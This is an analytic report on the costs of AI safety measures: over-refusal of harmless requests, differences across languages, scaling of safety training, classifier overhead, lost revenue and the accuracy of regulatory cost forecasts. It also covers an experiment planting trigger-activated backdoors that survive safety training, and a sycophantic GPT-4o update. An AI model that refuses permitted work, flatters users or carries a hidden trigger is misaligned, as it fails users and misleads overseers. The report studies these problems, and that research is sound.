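These test requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, were written to resemble dangerous ones, so the model would refuse far fewer requests in ordinary use. Still, none of the five ability tests would have shown the problem, even though a customer who is refused an answer is no better off than if the model couldn't give one.

### The cost in other languages

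Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with copies whose refusals had been removed. They gave both versions harmless but suspicious-looking requests in English and five other languages, and had another AI model judge which answer was more helpful. Their "safety cost" is roughly how often the judge chose the answer from the copy without refusals.

The results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that people using other languages "consistently" bear a higher cost than people using English. Averaged over the five other languages, the cost was 19.3 points higher than in English for Gemma-3, 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5 and only 0.6 points higher for Llama-3.3, but 10.3 points lower for Qwen3. Yoon and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training that often has no effect outside English. Part of the difference between languages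 came from the length of the answers. Among answers of similar length, the gap was 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

The word "cost" is also a little misleading, because a safety cost below 50% means that the judge preferred the safety-trained model more often than not. For Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.3 taken together, the safety-trained versions won about 59% of comparisons even in Chinese, Korean and Thai. The finding for these models is mostly that speakers of other languages benefited less from safety training than English speakers did.

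Even that benefit may not be real, because removing the refusals may have damaged the copies in other ways, which would make the safety-trained models look better. Yoon and colleagues checked performance on ordinary tasks and found that any such damage was similar across languages, so the comparison between languages is more reliable than the overall level.

The paper also reports a cleaner test, which compared two copies of Qwen3-8B that differed only in a quarter of their training examples. For one copy, that quarter was English safety examples, and for the other it was ordinary examples. The judge preferred the copy without safety training in 57.9% of English comparisons and 41.6% of those in other languages. Safety training therefore led to answers that were judged worse mainly in English, the reverse of the paper's main finding. The test covered only one small model, but it suggests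 that which speakers get worse answers depends on the language of the safety examples.

### Whether larger models cost more to make safe

Canale measured how much training a model needs to reach a fixed safety target, which is closer to a development tax than a performance tax. He models this burden as

B(N) = aNᵅ,

where N is the number of parameters and *a* is a constant. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model. With α = 0.48, for example, a model ten times as large needs about three times as much computing to correct. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to the model, safety takes up a shrinking share of it.

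Canale preregistered his studies, publishing the methods and decision rules before he saw the results, so that he could not choose the analysis that gave the most convenient answer. In the main experiment, he corrected Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for reducing false answers and 0.48 for reducing risky stated preferences, such as a wish for power. It was 0.89 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but the margin of error was too wide to tell whether the burden grows more slowly than the model. In a separate analysis of small text classifiers trained to withstand manipulated inputs, the exponent was 0.60.

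These exponents may understate how fast the burden grows for the largest models. When Canale left out models below 3 billion parameters, the exponent for risky preferences rose from 0.48 to 0.71, and he can't rule out that the burden grows in proportion to model size among the largest models. The result for false answers is partly due to the fixed target of 10%. The largest model started at 12% and needed little correction, while the smallest started at 53%. When the target was instead to halve each model's error rate, the exponent was about 0.57.

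Canale also stresses that he tested one training method for each problem, used questions with only two possible answers, and makes no claim about today's leading models. He repeated two of the analyses on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and got similar results, but the result for risky preferences depended on the smallest model.

He found a much larger difference between known and unknown problems. In five models, he planted a hidden behaviour that appeared only after a certain phrase. When the safety training included the phrase, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour. When it did not, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. An estimate based on known problems could therefore be far too low for the ones developers haven't found.

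### The running cost of filters

Developers also use separate programs, called classifiers, to check users' requests and the model's answers. Classifiers don't change the model's abilities, but they sometimes block harmless requests, and they use computing power every time someone uses the model. Leike's measure applies directly to this extra computing, so a classifier that adds 20% to the cost of running a model is a 20% tax.

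The AI developer Anthropic has published figures for two generations of filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000, so the estimate is imprecise. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the extra refusals were of harmless queries.

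*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper design. A simple check reads signals the model already produces while writing its answer, and passes only suspicious conversations to a more expensive classifier. This system costs less than a fortieth as much as an intermediate version, which cost about 50% more than the first generation. The new filters therefore cost less than 4% of what the first-generation filters did (1.5 / 40 = 3.75%). If the first generation's overhead of 23.7% still applied, the new overhead would be under 1% of the model's running cost. The true figure could differ, because Anthropic tested the filters with different models.

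The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The earlier 0.38% was an increase in refusals, whereas the 0.05% is the share of all traffic flagged, including any requests the system was right to flag. Comparing the two therefore probably overstates or understates the improvement in wrongful refusals. Anthropic ran the new system without blocking anything, so it could not observe how users would react to a refusal.

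Overhead estimates can go out of date quickly. A regulator that relied on the 23.7% figure in 2025 would have expected far more overhead than the same company reported for the next generation a year later. Both figures cover only one kind of danger, and a developer that filters for several would have to add up the overhead for each.

### What outsiders can reproduce

Anyone with enough computing power can measure how much performance an open model, one whose parameters the developer has published, loses when safety training is added. The computing needed is modest. Huang and colleagues' training runs took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, and Canale's 67 main runs took 68 hours of chip time in total. Outsiders can also measure refusals of harmless test requests, differences between languages, and the amount of training needed to fix a known problem. Other researchers can verify all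 these estimates by repeating the work with the same models and tests.

Outsiders usually can't reproduce the tax from a developer's own safety training. They would need the developer's safety examples and the model as it was just before that training. Some developers publish an early version of a model, but the finished version usually differs from it in general instruction training as well as safety training. Removing refusals from a finished model gives only an approximate baseline, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge, and they could not apply their method to closed models.

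With a closed model, an outsider can send test requests through the public service and count the refusals, but often can't tell whether the model or a filter caused them. Measuring the performance tax requires the developer's unreleased version of the model. The overhead of the filters and the share of real requests they block are in the developer's records, so nobody outside Anthropic can check its figures of 23.7% and 0.05% without access to those records.

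Development costs are in the developer's accounts, although someone would have to decide how to divide the salary of a researcher who works on both safety and capabilities. The delay to a model's release is harder to establish, even with full access. A developer knows how long its safety work took, but if other work was happening at the same time, it can only estimate how much earlier it would have released the model without the safety work.

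## From a weaker model to lost revenue at an AI company

A safeguard that lowers a model's test scores by 5% may lower its developer's revenue by a different amount, or not at all. Revenue depends on how customers respond, and they care about prices, refusals, release dates and rival products as well as how capable the model is. AI companies could measure some of this response with experiments, but the safeguards that matter most are the hardest to test, and what companies have said about their losses is too vague to check.

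### Why a test score is not a sales figure

Customers pay for a model to do particular tasks. Suppose safety training lowers a model's score on a coding test from 82 to 80. A translation agency won't notice, and a software company might not either if its programmers check all the code anyway. But if a rival's model scores 81 and many customers buy the best coding model, the drop could lead the developer to lose much of its coding business.

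*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date, which roughly match Leike's three taxes. In its most extreme scenario, a project builds a system twice as capable as its rival's at half the price but loses because it finishes 100 days later. Kokotajlo was writing about which AI systems might come to dominate the world, but the distinction is also useful for revenue, because a safeguard that causes a delay matters most where customers sign up with whoever is first.

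A company's accounts rarely show which of these factors drove its sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by 144% in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when the company's models compared poorly with rivals', and also mentions a strong new model from OpenAI, problems with data retention and a possible summer lull. Anthropic put the effect of price cuts and discounts at about $600 million. Anyone attributing the slowdown to safety work would have to separate its effect from the effects of all these other factors.

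### A worked example

The effect of a safeguard on a company's yearly profit has five main parts:

change in profit = gains from trust + avoided liability − extra computing − profit on lost customers − profit on delayed sales.

Suppose an AI company has $1 billion in annual revenue and spends half of it on the computing needed to serve its customers, a cost that rises and falls with sales. The company adopts a safeguard that its rivals don't have. These figures and the assumptions below are only illustrative.

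- The safeguard adds 5% to computing costs, or $25 million. This reduces profit but not revenue.
- It wrongly refuses some requests, and customers who supply 3% of revenue leave. The company loses $30 million in revenue but saves the $15 million it spent on serving them.
- It delays a new model by a month. The model would have raised monthly revenue of $83 million by 12%, so the company loses $10 million in revenue and $5 million in profit.
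- Cautious customers, such as hospitals, choose the company because of the safeguard and add 1% to revenue.
- The yearly chance of a $500 million legal bill falls from 2% to 1%, which is worth $5 million on average.

The table gives the results in millions of dollars, first if the company acts alone and then if a rule binds all its rivals too.

| | Revenue, alone | Profit, alone | Revenue, common rule | Profit, common rule |
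|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 0 | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| Lost customers | −30 | −15 | −5 | −2.5 |
| A month's delay | −10 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Trust | +10 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoided liability | 0 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Total | −30 | −35 | −15 | −27.5 |

Under the common rule, annoyed customers can't switch to a less restricted product, so the table uses an assumed loss of only 0.5% of revenue, from people who stop using AI for the task. The company also loses the gain from trust, because every rival now offers the same protection. The revenue loss halves, from 3% to 1.5%, but the profit loss falls by only about a fifth, because the company still has to pay for the extra computing.

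The company may be able to pass some of its overhead on to customers. If all companies face the same extra cost, they can raise prices without losing customers to rivals. If the invented company recovers half of its overhead this way and no customers cut back, its profit falls by $15 million instead of $27.5 million, and customers pay the difference.

In practice, a rule seldom binds every rival. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could help competitors in less regulated places. In this example, a national rule would therefore probably cost the company between $5 million and $30 million in revenue from departing customers, depending on how good the foreign alternatives are.

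### Which assumptions matter most

The $25 million for computing depends on what the company pays for extra capacity, though it looks like the firmest number in the example. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on computing under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. The safeguard would cost $50 million if the invented company had to pay double for extra capacity, and almost nothing if it had idle machines.

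If the company were already using all its machines and couldn't get more, it could handle only 1/1.05 of its former business. Revenue would fall by about 4.8%, or $48 million, so even a pure computing overhead reduces revenue when machines are scarce.

It is also uncertain how much a company saves by no longer serving customers who leave. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing while its customers can reduce their usage fairly quickly. A company with fixed commitments saves nothing when a customer leaves unless it can sell the capacity to someone else. In the example, saving nothing would double the profit lost on departing customers to $30 million.

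The number of customers who leave is the hardest assumption to justify. Leike points out in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that companies that build a model into their own software can switch to another particularly easily. If the customers who left accounted for 10% of revenue instead of 3%, the invented company would lose $100 million in sales. It might cut its prices to keep them, but then it would lose revenue through the lower prices. The $600 million that Anthropic attributed to price cuts and discounts equals about 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue, though nothing suggests that safeguards caused those cuts and discounts.

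If a new model is delayed by a month, customers keep paying for the existing one, so the company does not lose the whole month's revenue of $83 million. But the delay can cost well over $10 million if it also pushes back every later model. If new models double a company's revenue each year, releasing them all a month late lowers revenue by 5.6% for as long as the delay persists. For the invented company, that is $56 million a year.

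### Experiments that could replace the assumptions

The obvious way to measure how customers respond to a safeguard is to give it to a random group of users and compare their spending with everyone else's. AI companies already have the tools to do this. Before releasing an update to ChatGPT, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, which answers they prefer and how much they use it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

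For many safeguards, though, the control group would be unsafe. If a filter stops people from getting help with biological weapons, a proper control group would need access to that help, and a revenue estimate doesn't justify that risk. A company can still compare two filters that both meet the required level of safety but differ in how often they refuse harmless requests. It can also imitate a safeguard's side effects. If a filter slows answers by half a second, the company can add another half-second delay for randomly chosen users, without changing their filter, and see whether they spend less. These experiments estimate the revenue lost to refusals and delays, but not any revenue lost by blocking dangerous uses.

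As with displacement in the cookie tests, random assignment also can't show the effect of a rule that applies to every company. People in the restricted group can switch to an unrestricted rival, which they couldn't do under an industry-wide rule. A regulator considering such a rule would therefore have to adjust the measured loss downwards, but couldn't tell from the experiment by how much.

Business customers also complicate the experiment because colleagues share accounts, code and automated systems, so a refusal that one employee receives can hold up the work of others. The company therefore has to assign whole businesses to each group, rather than individual employees, and it may not have many large ones. Rijo reports that about 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic $100,000 or more over 12 months, including about 1,900 above $1 million and 250 above $10 million. If Anthropic split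 the 250 largest at random, each group would have 125, and one big customer changing supplier for unrelated reasons could change a group's revenue by more than the safeguard does.

In a staged release, the company introduces a safeguard to randomly chosen customers first and to the rest a few months later, using the waiting group for comparison, so no customer goes without it permanently. But the company may replace the model it is testing before a business with an annual contract has a chance to cancel. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in its first year. Keeping customers in the same groups through several model launches would help, but only for safeguards mild enough that a long wait is acceptable.

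Researchers could also compare countries if a law required the safeguard in only one of them. But parallel trends are hard to assume in an industry where sales can rise by half in three months. If revenue grew by 45% in the country with the law and 50% in the other, the comparison would show a loss of about 3% even if the law had no effect. Multinational customers can also buy through an office in the other country, and a developer may use the safeguard everywhere because that's easier.

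Finally, a company can let customers choose between a standard version and a stricter one. Suppose it offers randomly selected customers 5% off the stricter version, and the discount raises the share who choose it from 20% to 50%. Then about 30% of customers prefer the standard version, but the difference is worth less than 5% of the price to them. This is a cheap way to put a price on ordinary annoyances, such as overly cautious answers about medicine. It is useless for dangerous abilities, because people who want to misuse them will pick the standard version. Customers' choices also don't reflect harm to other people.

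Rivals' actions can complicate all of these designs. In September 2026, Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). A rival's launch during a randomised experiment affects both groups about equally, so the comparison remains valid. But it could bias a comparison between countries, because the launch might matter more in one country than in the other. And no small experiment can show how rivals would respond once the safeguard applied to all of the company's customers. They might advertise fewer refusals, cut prices or adopt the safeguard themselves.

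### How many users an experiment needs

Even when an experiment is safe and well designed, it may be too small to detect the effect. A common rule of thumb for the number of users in each group is

n = 16 (s / d)²,

where *d* is the smallest difference in average spending that the company wants to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of spending across users. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is a rounded version of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, in which 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%.

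Spending on a chatbot can vary enormously. If 1% of users pay a fixed subscription and everyone else pays nothing, the standard deviation is about ten times the mean. To detect a change of 0.5% in average spending, the company then needs

n = 16 × (10 / 0.005)² = 16 × 2,000² = 64 million users per group.

| Change to detect | Standard deviation equal to the mean | Three times the mean | Ten times the mean |
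|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 640,000 | 5.8 million | 64 million |
| 1% | 160,000 | 1.4 million | 16 million |
| 5% | 6,400 | 57,600 | 640,000 |

Even a 0.5% change in revenue can matter to an AI company, since half a per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $85 million. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so OpenAI could have run an experiment on 128 million people. But the experiment would have involved about a quarter of all users and left half of those without the safeguard.

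Companies can reduce the number of people an experiment needs by using what they already know about each user. If past spending accounts for 75% of the variation in current spending, the experiment needs only a quarter as many people, or 16 million per group. This works well for steady subscribers but badly for fast-growing businesses. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning its existing customers together were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Their past spending may be a poor predictor of which of them will grow most.

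An AI company has too few business customers to detect a small effect. Suppose Anthropic divided all 11,900 of its customers that spend more than $100,000 into two groups, and the standard deviation of their spending was three times the mean. It could reliably detect only a change of about 16% or more. If the safeguard cut spending by 10%, the experiment would fail to detect the effect more often than not.

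A company could measure usage instead, since it varies less than spending. But usage can be a poor guide to revenue, as it was in Meta's test of hiding likes. Regulators should therefore be wary when a company reports "no significant effect" on revenue. They should ask for the confidence interval and the smallest loss the experiment could have detected.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of an update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update was meant partly to make better use of feedback and memory, and it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because tests on a small number of users had favoured the update.

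OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later said that the launch was a mistake and that it would block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good.

This case shows that short experiments can mislead. OpenAI's tests missed a fault that became obvious within days of the full release. If the company had treated the less flattering version as a safeguard and the update as the alternative, its test would have suggested that the safeguard made users less happy, and a regulator could have mistaken that for evidence of a commercial cost.

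However, the case doesn't show that flattery would have lost OpenAI money. In its account of the tests, the company mentions ratings, preferences and usage, but not payments. The update was in full use for only about three days, too short for most monthly subscribers to reach a renewal date. It also combined several changes, so even a measured fall in revenue would not have shown the effect of flattery alone. People who enjoy flattery might have stayed for years, or left once they stopped trusting the answers.

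### Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are majority-owned by Chinese businesses, wherever they operate, citing security risks. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Unlike most safety costs, the initial loss is fairly easy to estimate, because Anthropic could add up what the excluded accounts had been paying.

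Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion, a rate of about $5.5 billion a year. If "low hundreds of millions" means $100 million to $300 million a year, the company gave up roughly 2% to 5% of its revenue. That is substantial for a voluntary measure, but nobody outside the company can confirm the figure without the list of accounts and the period it covers.

The true cost could be much higher or lower. A year later, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about 12 times as large. If revenue from the excluded customers had grown at the same pace, it would have reached $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion a year by then. But if Anthropic was short of computing capacity and other customers were waiting, it could have sold the freed capacity to them and may have lost very little.

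According to Zhou, Anthropic also warned investors that future American rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China. These rules could also bind its American rivals, but not Chinese developers. The 2025 figure would be a poor guide to the cost of such rules, because it came from a decision Anthropic made alone.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of the model. It warned that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated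 purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That gives it some freedom to accept slower progress and revenue growth, but investors can't tell from its warning whether to expect a loss of 0.1% or 10%.

Mowshowitz thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic, which he runs, had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This may be the delay described in the prospectus. Either way, Anthropic delayed without waiting for a common rule, which counts somewhat against Mowshowitz's reading.

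The company also moved more than 100 technical employees off teams that make models more capable and onto work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic could easily calculate their salaries, which are a development cost, but it is much harder to value what they would otherwise have built.

The journalist Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". Anthropic held back some launches until it had better filters against misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. A late launch loses sales immediately, while a delay in pre-training loses them only months later, when the model would have gone on sale. Limiting employees' use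 may slow the company's engineers without visibly reducing sales.

Amodei did not put a figure on any of this in the passages Johnson quotes, but the growth figures suggest a possible range. If a six-week delay had pushed back all of Anthropic's growth by six weeks, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have been about 16% lower, a loss of roughly $2.75 billion. If customers had spent almost as much on the existing models instead, the loss would have been close to zero. The first assumption overstates the loss, because revenue also grows when new customers start using existing models.

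To narrow the range, Anthropic could start with the launches it postponed, comparing customers' spending just before and after each release with the forecasts it made before the postponement. This would give a rough estimate of the sales lost per week of delay, though a rival's launch in the same week as the release could distort it.

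## How cost estimates are distorted and how truthful ones can be rewarded

A company can give a regulator a misleading estimate of a safety rule's cost without falsifying any data, because it chooses what to compare, when to measure and which results to publish. Government forecasts are unreliable too. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) found that forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 of 28 rules and too low for 3. Regulators can make honesty more profitable, for example by paying auditors directly so that companies don't, or by fining companies whose estimates fail a later test. But most of these schemes depend on someone eventually finding out the true cost, which is difficult when the cost is lost revenue.

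### Ways to bias an honest-looking estimate

The table lists six choices that can distort an estimate, each with an example of how an AI developer might make it.

| Choice | Effect on the estimated cost | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A convenient question | Either way | Reporting the sales it would lose if it alone adopted a filter, when the proposed rule would bind its rivals too (too high) |
| An inflated baseline | Too high | Comparing revenue under the rule with an optimistic sales forecast |
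| A badly built compliant version | Too high | Training a model to refuse with crude examples, then measuring the damage |
| No time to adapt | Usually too high | Measuring the computing cost of the first version of a filter |
| Excluded traffic or tasks | Either way | Leaving out biologists, whose harmless questions the filter blocks most often (too low) |
| Selective publication | Either way | Running 20 tests and publishing only the one with the largest loss (too high) |

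A company can defend most of these choices, and it may make some of them with no wish to mislead.

The baseline, meaning sales without the rule, is easy to inflate in a fast-growing industry. Suppose an AI company would sell $140 million next year without a rule and $133 million with it, a loss of 5%. If the company forecasts $150 million without the rule, the loss appears to be $17 million, or 11%. A 7% error in the sales forecast more than doubles the estimated cost.

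The company also builds the compliant version of its product, and if it opposes the rule, it has little reason to build that version well. Xie and colleagues found that rewording the safety training examples can remove most of the loss in a model's reasoning score. A developer that tested only the original examples could accurately report the larger loss, even though most of it was avoidable.

Early measurements can be too high for a similar reason. Anthropic's second generation of filters, for example, needed far less extra computing than its first. But a short test can underestimate a cost, because customers with annual contracts can't leave before the test ends.

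Leaving cases out of a test can bias a cost estimate in either direction. Google's headline results for its cookie replacements left out traffic that the tools could not yet handle, which made publishers' losses look smaller. An AI company that opposed a filter could make the filter's cost look larger by testing it mainly on chemists.

Selective publication can make a safeguard appear to cost money when it doesn't. Suppose a safeguard has no effect on revenue, and a company runs 20 separate experiments on it, each with a standard error of one percentage point. On average, the worst of the 20 results will show a loss of about 1.9%, and an auditor who checked only that experiment would find nothing wrong with it.

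### Reasons to understate a cost

Companies don't always want a high cost estimate. A developer that sells its models as safe has a reason to report that its safeguards cost little, and researchers promoting a new method of safety training have a reason to report the same about their method.

A company may also want a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself. In the working paper behind their review, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) suggest that the chemical company du Pont may be an example. Du Pont held patents on promising substitutes for CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so it may have seen a ban as a chance to gain market share. A large AI developer that has already built cheap filters might likewise tell a regulator that everyone can afford them.

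The form of the rule also affects whether companies gain by overstating or understating their costs. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1977 analysis by the economist Evan Kwerel. If a regulator plans to charge for each tonne of pollution, companies gain by understating the cost of cleaning up, because the regulator will then expect a low charge to be enough. If it plans to issue tradable permits to pollute, they gain by overstating the cost, because it will then issue more permits. Kwerel showed that a suitable combination of charges and permits can make it most profitable for companies to report their costs truthfully.

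### How accurate past forecasts were

Most of the evidence on forecasts comes from environmental and workplace safety rules, many issued by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Harrington and colleagues compared the agencies' own forecasts with later estimates of what the rules cost. They generally counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 25% of the later estimate.

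*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarises this review and several others. The table shows three reviews that report comparable counts for total cost.

| Review | Rules | Forecast too high | Forecast too low | About right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 at most |
| US Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
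| A British study, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The count in the first row is "11 at most" because the researchers could not classify every rule. In their working paper, they left six of the 25 rules undetermined. The reviews also overlap, since the budget office took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues.

The total cost of a rule is roughly the cost per unit, such as a factory or a tonne of pollution, multiplied by the number of units. Harrington and colleagues found that the two American agencies often predicted unit costs accurately, and otherwise overestimated them about as often as they underestimated them. The agencies overestimated total costs mainly because they expected the rules to achieve more than the rules did.

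Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in total. If only 60 factories comply and each spends $250,000, the total is $15 million. The agency's forecast of the total was a third too high, even though it underestimated the cost per complying factory. Similarly, the industry spent far less than predicted on a 1976 rule on coke ovens, largely because many plants did not fully comply. Such a rule costs less than expected but also provides less protection.

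Some forecasts were too high because companies found cheaper methods. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making the refrigerant HFC-134a, but from 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioners instead of a CFC. Industry predicted that cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations could cost as much as $1,500 a ton, but by 1999 permits to emit a ton were selling for about $150. Officials estimated that a limit on a farm chemical would require destroying at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers took precautions and only three cows had to be destroyed.

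Harrington and colleagues also describe pressures on the agencies that forecast costs. Agencies depend on industry for much of their data. They sometimes estimate the highest plausible cost, because a forecast that proves too low could embarrass them or weaken the rule in court. They may soften a rule late in the process without updating the estimate. When a forecast is too low, companies complain and the agency corrects it, but nobody has the same reason to complain about one that is too high.

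Companies' own forecasts seem to be worse. Simpson describes a 1997 study of 12 environmental and workplace rules by Hart Hodges, who relied mainly on industry estimates. In 11 of the 12 cases, the forecast was more than double the later figure. Harrington and colleagues object that the study sometimes compared a forecast with a later forecast rather than with actual costs.

Simpson gives good reasons why regulators should not reduce every forecast by some standard percentage. Suppose nine out of ten rules cost $80 million and the tenth costs $280 million. The average is $100 million, so an agency that forecasts $100 million every time will be right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Average ratios of forecast to actual cost also mislead. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, a forecast of $100 million is unbiased, but the ratio will be either 2 or 0.67,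 which averages 1.33.

Simpson found only 18 rules with usable figures for both total forecast cost and total actual cost, and could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. With so few rules, this is weak evidence that the forecasts were unbiased. Individual errors were large, with the ratio of forecast to actual cost ranging from about 0.2 to 11.

More recent case studies also found errors in both directions. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reviews 34 comparisons of forecasts with outcomes and reports a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. In the largest error he describes, the EPA underestimated costs because it failed to allow for delays in developing advanced biofuels. In 2013, the price of the credits that fuel companies needed was at times up to 1,400% above the EPA's cost estimate.

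These studies mostly measured what companies spent on compliance, which is easier to find out than lost revenue. Estimates of lost revenue could therefore have a worse record. Nobody has compiled a similar record for AI rules.

### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal's main duties fell on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as assessing students. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the Commission, estimated the cost of compliance. The study's project leader worked at CEPS, a Brussels think tank.

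The researchers started with an average AI system costing €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks the law would require, such as keeping records and testing accuracy, and priced the working hours, outside services and extra staff. The total was €29,277 per system, or about 17% of its development cost. They assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. They estimated that costs in 2025 would be about 36% lower than the basic estimate, because companies would do some of the work even without a law and would get quicker at the rest. Their estimate of the total cost to the global AI industry in 2025 was €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion.

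A few months later, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, published a much higher figure based on the same study. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller 2021) estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller added that this left out costs nobody could quantify, such as entrepreneurs moving abroad.

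The CEPS researchers objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by all expected investment in AI, although most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. They also wrote that he had ignored the work that companies would do anyway.

The effect of these two choices is easy to estimate. Mueller put the cost in 2025 at €10.9 billion in his press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. If CEPS is right about his method, this figure assumes that every AI system is covered, and the table shows the cost if smaller shares of systems are covered.

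| Share of AI systems covered | Cost in 2025 | Cost after the 36% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €0.5 billion | €0.3 billion |
| 10% | €1.1 billion | €0.7 billion |
| 15% | €1.6 billion | €1.0 billion |
| 35% | €3.8 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 100% | €10.9 billion | €7.0 billion |

The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk. Mueller argued that sectors making up about 35% of the economy were high-risk, and CEPS replied that the law covers only particular uses within those sectors. Even a 35% share would give only about a third of Mueller's total. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller himself says the debate depends on the share of systems that count as high-risk.

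Mueller has a better argument about companies' existing practices. The Commission said that companies already had to make their systems accurate to sell them. He told Tech Monitor that, if so, the law was hardly needed. The Commission answered that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' goodwill. Both have a point. If companies would do a task anyway, requiring it adds neither cost nor protection. The law makes a difference to companies that would not have done the work, and they face the full cost.

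Mueller also estimated that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS thinks he added two figures from its study, a maximum of €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. For a business with €10 million in sales and a 10% profit margin, €400,000 is 40% of a year's profit. But the setup is a one-off expense, so the cost falls to €71,400, or about 7% of profit, from the second year. A company that already has such a system pays less from the start.

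Commission staff said it would be misleading to include the cost of quality management systems in the estimate, because most companies that make AI already have them. That is doubtful for small software companies. Renda and colleagues report that many companies that sell only software had to certify a quality management system for the first time under the EU's rules for medical devices.

There are other reasons why their own estimate of the cost per system could well be too low, even though Mueller's total is much too high for the law as proposed. They priced in-house labour for certification work at €32 an hour, which most of the experts they consulted on this said was too little for AI specialists. They left out outside legal advice. Certification by an independent body, where a company needs it, would add €16,800 to €23,000 per system. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis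 of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out that the study also omitted wider market effects, such as higher consumer prices.

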